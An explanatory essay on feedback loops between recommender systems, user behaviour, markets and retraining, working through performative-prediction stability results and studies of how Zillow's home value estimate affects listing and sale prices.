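# Feedback loops between recommendation systems, attention, markets and training data

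## How recommendation, behaviour and training data form a loop

A recommendation system is software that chooses which few items a person sees from a stock too large to look through. It might choose the next video, the top post or the products on the first page of an online shop. Most of these systems base their choices on records of what people watched, clicked or bought before. But what people watch depends partly on what the system showed them. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a potentially endless cycle in which users' choices supply the training data, the trained recommender influences their next choices, and those choices feed the next round of training.

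Loops of this kind are older than software. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* points out that newspaper editors and cable producers also adjust their coverage to chase ratings, though over longer periods (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023). Almost a century ago, economists were already writing about forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. Computer scientists now call this effect performativity. It can make a forecast defeat itself, as when drivers jam the route that a traffic forecast recommended. Recommendations tend to be self-fulfilling because users click on what the model ranks highly, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026). For Pedreschi and colleagues, today's recommenders differ from a librarian or a television advertisement largely in reach and pace, because they operate on every kind of online platform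 and companies can retrain them with little or no human oversight.

### One video's trip round the loop

In this hypothetical example, a hobbyist uploads a ten-minute video about restoring a rusty bicycle.

In the first step, software called a ranking model scores items to determine which ones a person sees first. It predicts how many minutes of the bicycle video each viewer would watch, based on the viewer's history and the video's topic, length and channel. Nobody at the company looks at the prediction, but engineers made an important choice beforehand when they set the model to predict watch time rather than, say, whether viewers would be glad a week later that they had watched.

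Serving software then sorts the candidates by predicted watch time and puts the bicycle video near the top for anyone who has watched repairs before. Engineers often add hand-written rules at this stage. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from Berkeley, mentions rules for novelty and variety that keep a feed from becoming repetitive.

Some of the people who then watch the bicycle video would have searched for one anyway. Others watch it because it is at the top and already playing. Hardt gives a similar example, in which watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction, since a high prediction puts the video in a prominent place. The platform's logs do not separate these two effects. They record engagement, which means behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares, but not whether someone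 watched for ten minutes out of interest or inertia.

The hobbyist checks the numbers and makes more videos with the same style of title and thumbnail, and imitators do the same. After a few months the platform holds more bicycle restoration videos than it otherwise would, so the ranking model selects from a different set. The same incentive applies to any material that holds attention, harmless or not, and Gilbert and colleagues worry about creators who turn to outrage and conspiracy. Advertisers fund this by paying for space beside videos that draw viewers. The platform passes on a share, which the hobbyist spends on a better camera.

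Meanwhile, logging software has stored who saw what and for how long. A training program uses these logs to retrain the ranking model, which means fitting it again on newer data that its earlier version helped to produce. The data contain no watch times for videos that the old model placed where nobody looked. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, find the same gap in lending, where a lender learns about repayment only from the people who got a loan.

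Before the new model reaches everyone, engineers run an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old one. If the new version does better, it replaces the old one and predicts watch times for the hobbyist's next upload. Human researchers have traditionally chosen what to try, but *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that now do part of this work at YouTube.

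This long loop contains shorter ones. When a viewer swipes the bicycle video away, the app can react within seconds by changing its next choice, without retraining. Gilbert and colleagues, in a 2022 paper, call this "control feedback". They reserve "behavioural feedback" for a system that revises its own rule based on results, and "exo-feedback" for shifts in the outside world, such as makers changing what they film, which takes months. Retraining falls between seconds and months. The paper put the practical limit for large models at about once a day. Some video feeds retrain within minutes.

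All of this can happen without any change in people's tastes, because the time a person spends on a kind of content depends on what the system offered earlier. As Pagan and colleagues observe, the person's recorded profile can therefore shift while their interests stay the same.

### Direction, strength and speed

A reinforcing loop pushes a change further in the same direction. When the bicycle video gains viewers, the system's prediction for it rises, the system places it higher, and it gains more viewers. A correcting loop pushes a change back, as a thermostat does. A staff review can do this on a platform, and a price correction or trading halt can do it in a market. Engineers often call these two kinds of loop positive and negative feedback, but Pagan and colleagues warn that some writers use those words for good and bad results. Whether a loop is reinforcing is separate from whether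 its results are good, since a reinforcing loop may spread an excellent video.

Sometimes a loop weakens a pattern instead of reinforcing it. A celebrity's face in a thumbnail may predict clicks very well at first. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that once the recommender favours such thumbnails, video makers put the face on poor videos and its connection with clicks weakens.

Loop gain measures a loop's strength as the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks on each trip round it. Suppose a newsletter sends 100 extra viewers to the bicycle video on a single day. If the resulting better ranking brings 50 extra viewers on the next trip, the gain is one half, and the excess falls to 25 and then to about 12. If it brings 120, the gain is 1.2, and at that rate the excess is above 600 after ten trips. A disturbance grows only if the gain is above one, though real retraining needs more careful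 mathematics.

The loop's speed has two parts. Cycle time is how long one trip round the loop takes. Correction delay is the time between the start of a disturbance and the first action against it. They matter most relative to each other. If the platform retrains every day but takes three weeks to discover that people regret the hours they spent on bicycle content, the loop has gone round 21 times before anyone has grounds to intervene.

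Delays like that are hard to avoid because platforms rely on proxy metrics, measurable quantities used in place of goals that are hard to measure. Watch time, for example, is a proxy for satisfaction. Wang and colleagues report that satisfaction shows up only in sparse and noisy signals over days or weeks, and that a model can improve on a badly defined reward while users end up worse off. Proxies can also become less reliable with use. Gilbert and colleagues recall that once predicted clicks came to dominate social media feeds, clickbait made clicks a poorer sign of valuable content.

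### Amplification and instability

A reinforcing loop can amplify a difference and still settle at a finite level. An unstable loop does not settle, and instead grows without limit, oscillates, or ends in very different places from nearly equal starting points. People often confuse amplification with instability and assume that any reinforcing loop is about to grow out of control.

If the bicycle video has a lasting advantage instead of a one-day bump, such as a clearer thumbnail that attracts 100 extra viewers on every trip around the loop, a gain of one half raises the excess to 150, then 175, until it levels off near 200. The loop doubles the video's lead over an equally good rival with a less clear thumbnail.

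Amplification can still be severe. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of which was less interested, on average, in the item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers came from each group in proportion to its current share of users. Over 10,000 steps, the less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89, and the group sizes then held steady. The distortion was therefore large but stable by the definitions above.

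Correcting loops (negative feedback) can also be unstable, as Pagan and colleagues note. If a navigation service sends every driver to the empty road, that road fills, the service sends them all back, and the other road fills. Pagan and colleagues add that positive feedback is certain to cause instability only in linear systems, where effects stay proportional to causes. In other systems, the growth may level off. This is quite likely on a video platform because people have limited time and also listen to friends and family, two of the limits that Stray and colleagues list.

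Sensitivity to starting points is easier to miss because every measure may have levelled off. Suppose two equally good bicycle videos appear on the same morning, and a dozen chance clicks decide which one gets a million views. The loop is unstable in this sense even though both view counts eventually stop changing.

A model has reached a stable point when retraining it on the data it produces no longer changes it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of work on performativity, stresses that a stable point can be a poor one, so a company that retrains its model until it stops changing may still not achieve what it built the model to do.

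### Three claims to test

Much of the concern about these systems is based on three claims. These can be tested against the nine cases, which range from home valuations to ranking models that redesign themselves.

Placement changes what people watch, what they watch changes the next model, and the rewards change what creators publish. These links all exist, but that doesn't establish whether the loop as a whole makes a disturbance grow. The effects of the links multiply, so a single link that passes on only a tenth of a change cuts the gain of the whole loop to a tenth.

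Shorter loops can be less stable when correction is slow, because they complete more trips before the correction arrives. But speed can also help correcting loops. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable by checking the temperature many times a second. And where the gain is below one, more trips make a disturbance fade sooner. A fair test of the common view that shorter loops are less stable has to consider correction delay alongside cycle time.

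The remaining claim is that automating the stages makes loops harder to see, because it removes people who might notice something odd. But automated systems also keep lasting records of what they suggested and what users then chose, which Pedreschi and colleagues count among the novelties of these systems. A newspaper editor's hunches left no such record. Whether the records help depends on who has access to them and whether anyone examines them.

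### Why studies rarely cover the whole loop

Most studies examine only one link in the loop at a time. Stray and colleagues reviewed the evidence for a loop between what people engage with, what the platform shows them and what they think. Platforms tend to recommend more partisan videos to bots programmed to watch them. Political advertisements and cable news shift opinions slightly. People engage somewhat more with material they agree with. Each link holds in some setting, but the effects are often small, and the studies measured different things, so their results can't be combined to show a complete loop. The bot studies can also exaggerate how much extreme material a platform recommends if the bots click more persistently than people do.

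Stray and colleagues argue that the loop must pass through people's thoughts, because a feed that influences nobody is hard to call a problem. That requirement seems right for political polarisation but too strict for markets and training data. The bicycle video can crowd out other videos, earn its maker a living and skew the next model without changing anyone's beliefs.

According to Pedreschi and colleagues, researchers would need to record the recommendations, users' reactions and retraining at every round to follow a full loop. Typical datasets contain only users' choices, not how often the platform retrains. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) gathered 144 articles for *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*. The obstacle, they write, is that technology companies own the data, routinely run their own experiments and restrict outsiders' access to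 the results.

Companies' own A/B tests can also be biased, because both versions ordinarily train on the same logs and so each learns partly from the other's users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Google, reports signs of this in a test on a large live system. The new version, which favoured recently published content, ran in only some countries. Among the countries that kept the old version, those whose viewing had overlapped more with the test countries engaged more with the favoured content, apparently because the old version had learned from the new version's data. Training each version only on its own users' data would prevent this, but each would have less data to learn from, which biases the comparison in another way. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data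 Sharing* (2025) notes that fully isolating the two groups is often infeasible; people in one group also see posts that their friends in the other have liked.

Many researchers simulate the loop instead. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates an online shop whose recommender periodically retrains on the purchases it influenced. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of goods, but sales across the shop generally concentrated on a small set of products, which a study of individual shoppers alone would have missed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models a similar cycle in which users can also choose independently of the recommendations. Both models include the full loop, but they rely on assumptions about how people choose. For generative AI, Pappalardo and colleagues found only simulations in 2024, including all the work on model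 collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in a model trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

An experiment on real users is possible in principle. Stray and colleagues outline one for a platform suspected of promoting violent extremism. Researchers would first use a browser extension to add artificial engagement and see how the recommendations respond. They would then alter the feed and survey users' sympathies before and after. Finally, they would track what the same users go on to watch. Stray and colleagues suggest running the experiment for perhaps six months. Altering the feed is ethically awkward, so they propose that researchers might only make it less extreme than the platform's own.

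## When repeated retraining settles and when it runs away

In the newsletter example, extra viewers arrived from outside and the loop only passed them on. A ranking model also gets new evidence in every round, because viewers react to the video itself as well as to its position. Hardt separates these two influences in a model of watch-time prediction simple enough to solve by hand. The solution shows whether retraining settles and, if it does, where and after how many rounds.

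### A recursion for watch time

Suppose the average time people spend on a video is a × quality + b × current prediction. Quality is a fixed property of the video, and a is its weight. The coefficient b measures how strongly the model influences behaviour through the video's position. Hardt calls the quality term a stable signal because it stays the same whichever model is running.

Engineers then retrain the model on the watch times it helped to produce. If the training program minimises squared errors, its best prediction for each video is the average watch time in the logs. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, a common technique called regularisation. If m is the average watch time and p the new prediction, the program minimises (p − m)² + d × p², where d sets the size of the penalty. The minimum lies at p = m / (1 + d), which gives a recursion, a rule that produces each model from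 the one before:

new prediction = (a × quality + b × current prediction) / (1 + d)

The prediction stops changing when the new value equals the current one:

stable point = a / (1 + d − b) × quality

Each retraining multiplies the distance from this point by b / (1 + d), so that ratio is the loop gain. If the absolute value of b is less than 1 + d, retraining converges to the stable point wherever it starts. If it is greater, each round moves the model further away.

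In an example with invented numbers, the bicycle video has a quality of two minutes, a is 0.2 and there is no penalty. When b is 0.7, the stable point is 0.67 times quality, or about 1.33 minutes. If the model starts by predicting zero, retraining raises its prediction to 0.4 minutes, then 0.68, then 0.88. If it starts at five minutes, its prediction falls to 3.9 and then 3.1 as it moves toward the same stable point.

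At b = 0.95, the stable point is 4 times quality, or eight minutes. The loop needs 45 retrainings to remove 90% of the initial error, compared with seven at b = 0.7. After 12 retrainings, the prediction has risen every time but is still below half its final level. Someone watching could easily mistake this for a runaway loop unless they noticed that each rise was 5% smaller than the last.

At b = 1.1, retraining does not converge. Starting from zero, the model predicts more than ten minutes by the fourteenth retraining, although the video is only ten minutes long. Real viewers would stop the growth before then, so their response can be linear only over a limited range. A penalty of d = 0.2 restores convergence even if the response stays linear, with a stable point of 2 times quality, or four minutes.

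Engineers normally use regularisation to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. Here it damps the feedback loop but makes predictions less accurate. At the stable point, the model predicts four minutes while people actually watch for 4.8, because the penalty holds the prediction down. This error may not matter for a feed, because if a and b are the same for every video, the penalty scales all predictions equally and doesn't change their order.

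The same recursion covers self-defeating predictions, for which b is negative. At b = −0.5, each retraining moves the model to the other side of the stable point, half as far away as before, so it settles. At b = −1.2, without a penalty, the swings grow.

### What happens to the ranking

Hardt's more surprising result is that a weak but stable signal can determine the final ranking even when the system's influence is strong. If a click depends 90% on display position and 10% on quality, he argues, repeated retraining still ends up ordering items by quality, though the predicted values may be far from the true ones.

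Retraining can settle even when b is above one. Hardt considers a platform that rescales all its predictions to the same overall size after each retraining, which prevents runaway growth and keeps only the relative scores. For any positive b, these scores converge to the quality ranking unless they start exactly opposite to it. Each round, a measure of the angle between the scores and the quality ranking is multiplied by at most b / (a + b). This factor is 0.9 in Hardt's 90–10 example and approaches one as influence grows, so a platform with a strong loop takes a long time to identify the better videos. Hardt extends the argument to language models trained partly on their own output.

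This reassurance depends on the model influencing every video alike. When b differs between items, the worse item can win. Suppose video A contributes 0.2 through its quality and has b = 0.8, perhaps because its thumbnail works well only at the top of the page. Video B contributes 0.3 and has b = 0.5. The stable predictions are

A: 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.0

B: 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

If the predictions start at zero, the better video, B, leads for three retrainings and falls behind at the fourth. Both predictions then settle, so the loop is stable by the definitions above, but it ranks the worse video first. A penalty above 0.4 would put B back in front here, because it weakens the effect of later passes through the loop more than that of the first. Rescaling is not guaranteed to correct the ranking, because Hardt's proof for it excludes influence that distorts the quality ranking in this way.

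A company could detect the problem from its own records. In Hardt's model, three successive versions are enough to measure b for each item. A's predictions go from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.36, so the second change is 0.8 times the first. With no penalty, that ratio is b. The calculation works before the loop has settled, but it requires quality and influence to stay constant between rounds, so a redesigned home page or a sudden surge of interest in bicycles would make the estimate wrong. Few such measurements exist, though there are some for Zillow's home value estimate.

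Hardt also assumes that every item keeps appearing in the data often enough for the training program to learn from it. Real logs often violate this assumption, as with the videos that the old model placed where nobody looked. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines systems that learn outcomes only for the people they accept. It finds that retraining on those cases can misdirect the process and undermine the usual guarantees of convergence. An underrated video may therefore stay underrated because its low prediction keeps the system from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

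### Weak influence and a single stable model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, ask when retraining settles without assuming a straight-line response. Their condition combines three quantities:

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The earth mover's distance measures this shift as the least work needed to turn one distribution of data into another. Smoothness is a limit on how abruptly the slope of the training loss, the error that training minimises, can change. Curvature is how steeply that loss rises on either side of its minimum. High curvature helps retraining settle because it keeps each new model close to its best fit, so a small shift in the data moves the model only a little.

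Under this condition, retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also titled *Performative Prediction*, gives a version of the condition. For a single prediction whose changes only shift watch times up or down, that version reduces to Hardt's requirement that b be smaller than 1 + d.

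Perdomo and colleagues also show that every one of their assumptions is needed to guarantee that retraining settles. In one of their examples, the loss has no curvature. It is a straight line, so the best answer is always at one end of the allowed range. Retraining then jumps between the two ends forever, however weakly the model influences the data.

In another hypothetical example, drivers avoid a road whenever a navigation service forecasts at least a 50% chance of a jam, so the road stays clear. When the forecast is lower, they use the road and it jams. If the service retrains only on the latest day, its forecast alternates between 100% and 0%. No forecast is stable, because drivers' response to it always makes it wrong.

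Thresholds are common in practice. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk passes a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can greatly change the outcome. Similarly, when an app automatically plays only its top-scoring video, a tiny change in the scores can change which video plays. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore describe the old restrictions on influence as plainly false in practice. The condition of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that a loop that meets it will settle, but a loop that doesn't meet it may still settle.

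Even when only one model is stable, another may be more accurate because deploying it produces data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the most accurate one are close together when the model's influence on the data is weak and the loss is well behaved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a company sees there do not contradict its model. They also distinguish learning, which fits existing behaviour better, from steering, which changes behaviour so that it is easier to predict. Because steering also lowers error, a platform's predictions can improve without it understanding its users any better.

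### Several learners and chaos

Most people encounter more than one predictive system, and the systems respond to one another's effects. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several learners that all predict the same outcome. Their example is hedge funds that forecast a price and move it when they trade, with each fund's influence depending on its capital. In their model, each learner's prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, so each learner creates a correcting loop.

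The learners adjust their models step by step, and a fixed learning rate sets the size of the steps. Piliouras and Yu prove, under some technical conditions, that for a given total influence, small enough steps take every learner to the stable point, which in this setting is also the most accurate one. But for any fixed learning rate, in their case of two input features, the system becomes chaotic beyond some level of total influence. Total influence is the sum of all the learners' influence, so adding cautious learners can push a stable system past that level. A single learner with enough influence can too.

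The simulation tracks one weight between 0 and 1, with a stable point at 0.7. At a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, its formula takes the weight from 0.20 to almost 1, then to 0.84, 0.39 and 0.98, because updates overshoot the stable point. The formula implies that with each update, a small deviation from 0.7 moves to the other side and becomes about 2.15 times as large. At a learning rate of 0.02, it would instead shrink to about a quarter of its size with each update and die out. If the rate stays at 0.05 and each learner has an influence of one, small deviations die out with eight identical learners and grow with nine.

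Chaos here is meant in the sense defined by the mathematicians Li and Yorke: there is an infinite set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. The weights stay between 0 and 1, so the instability consists of bounded swings and sensitivity to the starting point. The theorem shows that such starting points exist, but not that most starting points behave this way, and its proof uses learners that all begin with the same model. In the simulations, the irregular behaviour persisted when the learners worked from noisy estimates of the data.

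### Stability on average

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the conditions on influence by changing what counts as stable. The result covers algorithms that update after each new observation and have "no regret", meaning that their average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Choosing at random among all the models such an algorithm has used so far, each with equal probability, gives a mixture that is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture generates.

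The proof is short because the guarantee for no-regret algorithms already holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next data point. People who react to a prediction are no worse than such an opponent, however abruptly or strongly they react. The theorem assumes that errors have an upper limit but assumes nothing about how predictions change behaviour. It also covers people who respond to a whole history of recommendations, and cases with several learners if each has no regret.

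The jammed road shows that forecasts can be stable in this sense while the traffic never settles. Suppose the service retrains on all past days instead of only the latest one. Its forecasts then run 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43%, and approach 50%. In hindsight, no fixed forecast would have done appreciably better. Yet the road is still clear one day and jammed the next, indefinitely.

The result is therefore compatible with the chaos that Piliouras and Yu found. They follow the learners' actual models at a fixed step size. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for ordinary gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, concerns the mixture of past models and uses steps that shrink over time. A sequence of models can change sharply from one to the next even if no single replacement would beat it on average. Farina and Perdomo suggest their theorem helps explain why common training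 methods don't produce runaway loops. That seems right for loops in which a developer retrains to reduce its own model's errors, but it doesn't rule out swings in what people see, buy or watch. Farina and Perdomo also point to known worst cases in which the stable model has the largest error of any model.

In their follow-up on deployments, Farina and Perdomo find a mixture with far fewer models. The number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to the number of model parameters, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. This is a useful reduction for a small model, but the bound helps little in practice for a ranking model with millions of parameters, particularly at a company that releases a few dozen versions a year. Farina and Perdomo also show that when influence is weak enough to meet the older stability condition, averaging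 the parameters of the models in their mixture gives one model that is itself stable.

### Does a shorter cycle make a loop less stable?

None of these conditions contains the number of days between retrainings. Cycle time matters through the number of rounds that fit into the correction delay:

growth before correction = gain ^ (correction delay / cycle time)

The following figures use an invented gain and a 30-day correction delay to illustrate how much of a disturbance remains when the correction begins.

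| Retraining | Rounds in 30 days | Gain 1.1 | Gain 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 | 1.1 times | 90% |
| Weekly | 4.3 | 1.5 times | 64% |
| Daily | 30 | 17 times | 4% |

With a gain of 1.1, moving from monthly to daily retraining turns a slight excess into a large one before the first review, whereas with a gain of 0.9 the same change nearly eliminates the disturbance by then. So the claim that tighter loops are less stable can hold only when the gain is above one. Even then, faster correction can cancel the effect of more frequent retraining. If the company retrains daily and reviews after three days, the disturbance grows to only 1.3 times its original size.

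The table also assumes that the gain per round stays the same when rounds get shorter, which may well be false. A day of viewing supplies about a thirtieth of a month's new data. Suppose a daily update gives the latest day a weight of one-thirtieth and the old model the remaining weight. In Hardt's recursion with b = 1.1 and no penalty, the gain per day is then about 1.003, so a disturbance grows to about 1.1 times its size in 30 days, almost the same as with monthly retraining.

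Hardt analyses the extreme case, in which the company updates and redeploys the model after every observation. With small enough steps, retraining still approaches the stable point as long as b is below 1 + d. For reinforcing loops, complete retraining has the same threshold, so small updates slow a runaway loop but do not stop it. If the steps do not shrink over time, the model keeps fluctuating around the stable point because each observation is noisy.

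For self-defeating predictions, small frequent updates can be the safer choice. At b = −3, each complete retraining without a penalty triples the error and reverses its direction. If each day's data has a weight of one-thirtieth, the error instead shrinks by about 13% a day. Piliouras and Yu's learners also settled when they took smaller steps.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a comparison of two strategies for how often to release a retrained model. One releases the model after every update, and the other collects more data and makes many private updates before each release. Both converge under the same condition on the model's influence. Frequent release works particularly well when influence is weak. Waiting converges faster when influence is stronger, but it uses more data in exchange for fewer releases.

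Frequent retraining is risky when each new batch of data can still replace most of what the model learned earlier. A large platform may collect enough data in a day to refit a model completely. Even in a system that otherwise changes slowly, a new video's first few hundred views can almost entirely determine the model's predictions about it, because there is no earlier data on that video.

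## Zillow's home value estimate

Outsiders have rarely measured how strongly a prediction changes behaviour (Hardt's b) in a real system. One exception is the American property website Zillow, which publishes an estimated market value, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) measured how sellers and buyers respond to the estimate and how their prices then change it.

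### From estimate to sale price and back

Fu and colleagues divide a sale into four stages. Before a home goes on the market, its owner can consult the Zestimate when choosing a listing price. Zillow then revises the estimate using the listing price and any new details in the advertisement. Buyers see the revised estimate just below the listing price, and it may influence what they pay. After the sale, Zillow revises the estimate again using the sale price.

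The loop reaches other homes because Zillow's software, much like an estate agent, values a home by averaging the prices of similar homes that were recently on the market. It may use hundreds of them, though the website usually shows only five to ten. If a three-bedroom house sells for too much because its owner and buyer both trusted an estimate that was too high, the estimates for similar houses rise, and their owners see those estimates when they decide to sell.

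### Software updates as outside shocks

From March 2019 to March 2021, Fu and colleagues recorded the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks. Their main sample contains 38,491 homes that came up for sale. They had to save the estimates as they appeared, because Zillow recalculates its chart of past estimates with its current software, so the chart can differ greatly from what people saw at the time.

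Estimates and listing prices are often both high because a home is good. To isolate the estimate's influence on listing prices, Fu and colleagues used updates to Zillow's software in April, June and October 2019, which abruptly changed how features such as floor area and age affected the estimate. If an update raised the estimates of older houses and their owners immediately began asking for more, the higher estimates would be the likely cause. This method, called instrumental variables, assumes that people did not change their own view of the same features in the same way at the same time.

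Across 17,364 listings in 2019, a 1% higher Zillow estimate before listing raised the listing price by 0.733%. The increase was 0.579% for homes listed within about a month of an update, where a coincidence is least likely.

After listing, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%, with the listing price held fixed. This figure is much less certain because it comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh and only from the June and October updates. Texas sales are excluded because the state doesn't require public disclosure of sale prices. Without the June update, the effect falls to 0.054% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

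Zillow confirms that it uses listing prices in its estimate, but their effect is harder to measure. Among homes recorded the day before listing, a 1% higher listing price went with a 0.539% higher estimate. Among homes recorded the day after, it went with a 0.565% higher estimate. Most of that relationship therefore existed before Zillow could have seen the listing price, so the 0.565% figure does not isolate the effect of the listing price. The true effect could well be larger. Zillow claims a median error of 6.9% for homes off the market and 1.9% for homes on it, which suggests that it relies heavily on listing prices.

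### Why errors fade in the simulation

Fu and colleagues used these figures to simulate 10,000 similar homes, each worth 100 and normally listed at 102. A few come up for sale each week. For homes off the market, the estimate is the average of the previous week's listing and sale prices, adjusted for the usual gap between the two. In week 21, they add an error averaging 20 to every estimate. Listing and sale prices jump, then return to normal after about 60 weeks. When the error starts in sale prices instead, recovery takes about 20 weeks.

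Under their formulas, the owner of a home with an estimate of 120 lists it at 116.7 instead of 102. The revised estimate then rises to 128.3, because the simulation adds part of the excess in the listing price to the existing error. But the buyer pays only 102.3, since sale prices respond weakly to the estimate. Fu and colleagues attribute the fading of the error mainly to each measured effect being below one. But the error can still grow at one stage, as it does in the revised estimate, so the combined effect of all the stages has to be below one for the error to fade.

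The simulation also leaves out the possibility that a listing price inflated by a wrong estimate raises what the buyer pays. In the regression that produced the 0.081 figure, a 1% higher listing price went with a 0.939% higher sale price. If that relationship were entirely causal, the buyer in the example would pay about 116, and the sale price would carry roughly 80% of the original error, compared with about 70% for the listing price. The loop gain would still be below one, but an error would take seven to eleven trips round the loop to shrink to a tenth of its size. Homes in Boston and Pittsburgh took about ten weeks from listing to closing, so recovery through sale prices could be slow. This scenario is probably too pessimistic, because better homes have both higher listing prices and higher sale prices. Fu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the listing price itself.

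Averaging across homes weakens individual errors further. If one of 100 comparable homes sells for 20% too much, the average rises by only 0.2%, and another selling for 20% too little would cancel that increase. Only an error shared by many homes has much effect on later estimates. Zillow also appears more likely to hide an estimate that is far from the listing price. When Fu and colleagues added a rule like this to the simulation, listing prices recovered faster.

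### A check against the March 2020 emergency

To test the simulation against real prices, Fu and colleagues used the declaration of a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020. They looked at homes listed before the declaration that found a buyer after it. After adjusting for the homes' features and the area's sales in 2019, they identified postcodes where these homes sold for unexpectedly high prices relative to their listing prices, and others where they sold for unexpectedly low ones. They then compared later listings in the two groups of postcodes. If the loop sustained or amplified disturbances, the gap between the groups should have persisted or widened.

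The table gives the approximate gap in per cent. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Homes listed in 2020 | Estimate before listing | Listing price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 5.6 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| May–June | 4.8* | 4.3* | 4.7* |
| July–August | 4.5 | 4.9* | 2.7 |
| September–October | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| November–December | 4.0 | 2.3 | −2.7 |

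The gap in listing prices grew until the summer and was no longer statistically significant for homes listed from September onward, about six months after the declaration. The gap in sale prices was clear only for homes listed in May and June. The gap in Zillow's estimates was still 4.0% at the end of the year, but that figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the earlier gaps.

These results fit a loop with a gain below one. But every postcode had Zestimates, so the comparison can't show whether the gaps would have closed sooner without them.

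### A loop between accuracy and trust

In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) agree that an error in a single home's estimate gradually fades. They also expect no market-wide bubble, because errors for different homes are unrelated. They are concerned about a second loop, in which the estimate's apparent accuracy and people's reliance on it affect each other.

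In their model, the estimate is the average sale price of a group of similar homes. Buyers and sellers combine it with their own valuation, and reliance is the weight they give it. Zillow cannot observe a home's true value, so it measures its error by comparing estimates with sale prices. When people rely on the estimates, sale prices move closer to them and the measured error shrinks. People see the smaller error and rely on the estimates more. Apart from a very small term, the model reduces to two equations:

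reported error = (1 − reliance) × error measured before publication

reliance = own error² / (own error² + reported error²)

Malik and Manzoor give an example with homes worth $1 million. Before Zillow publishes any estimates, its measured error is $20,000, while people's own valuations are off by $10,000. Reliance on Zillow's estimates starts at 20%, which reduces the reported error to $16,000. That raises reliance to 28%, and the process continues until reliance reaches 50%. Zillow then reports an error of $10,000, but its true error is nearly $19,000.

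In this example, the error measured before publication is exactly double people's own error, which is the boundary between two outcomes. If it is any lower, reliance rises to 100%. Sale prices then match the estimates, so the reported error is zero, and the data contain nobody's own judgement of a home. Prices become erratic, with some homes selling for too much and others for too little. A more accurate algorithm is more likely to lead to this outcome because people trust it more from the start.

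Actual reliance seems to be much lower. Malik and Manzoor, who also used Zillow's software updates, found that reliance averaged 15%, so a $10,000 higher Zestimate raised the expected sale price by $1,500. Their equations imply that the loop gain near a point of partial reliance is twice the reliance. At 15% reliance the gain is 0.3, so a small rise in trust would die out.

This calculation assumes that reliance has settled, and reliance could be much higher than average in some places. Malik and Manzoor describe a dozen unusually high sales of similar-sized homes in one Austin neighbourhood. If trust in the estimates grows faster than prices correct, such homes could stay overpriced. Malik and Manzoor expect the overpricing to end when sellers can no longer find buyers at the estimated price and people stop trusting the estimates.

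Around the time of a software update in June 2021, the average width of the range Zillow displayed with each estimate increased from 22.7% to 24.7%, even though the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. Malik and Manzoor suggest that the earlier ranges were too narrow, which would mean Zillow had been overconfident. But Zillow may have only changed how it calculates the ranges, and Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that the episode does not confirm their model.

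### Errors that push prices only upward

Errors average out only if overestimates and underestimates have opposite effects. In *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) argue that both raise prices in a seller's market. When an estimate is too low, bidders who have visited the home still pay its real value, and the software wrongly treats the higher price as a rise in the location's value. When an estimate is too high, the seller gets that price, and neighbours conclude that their own homes are worth more.

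Suppose two homes are each worth $300,000 but have estimates of $290,000 and $310,000. The errors average to zero. If each home sells for its value or its estimate, whichever is higher, the sale prices are $300,000 and $310,000. These prices average $5,000 too high, and that average feeds into the next estimates.

Silaghi and colleagues simulated a city of about a million homes in which prices kept rising without any outside inflation, and rose faster when the estimates had larger errors. This result follows almost directly from their assumption that no home sells below its estimate. The simulation also sets no limit on what buyers can afford.

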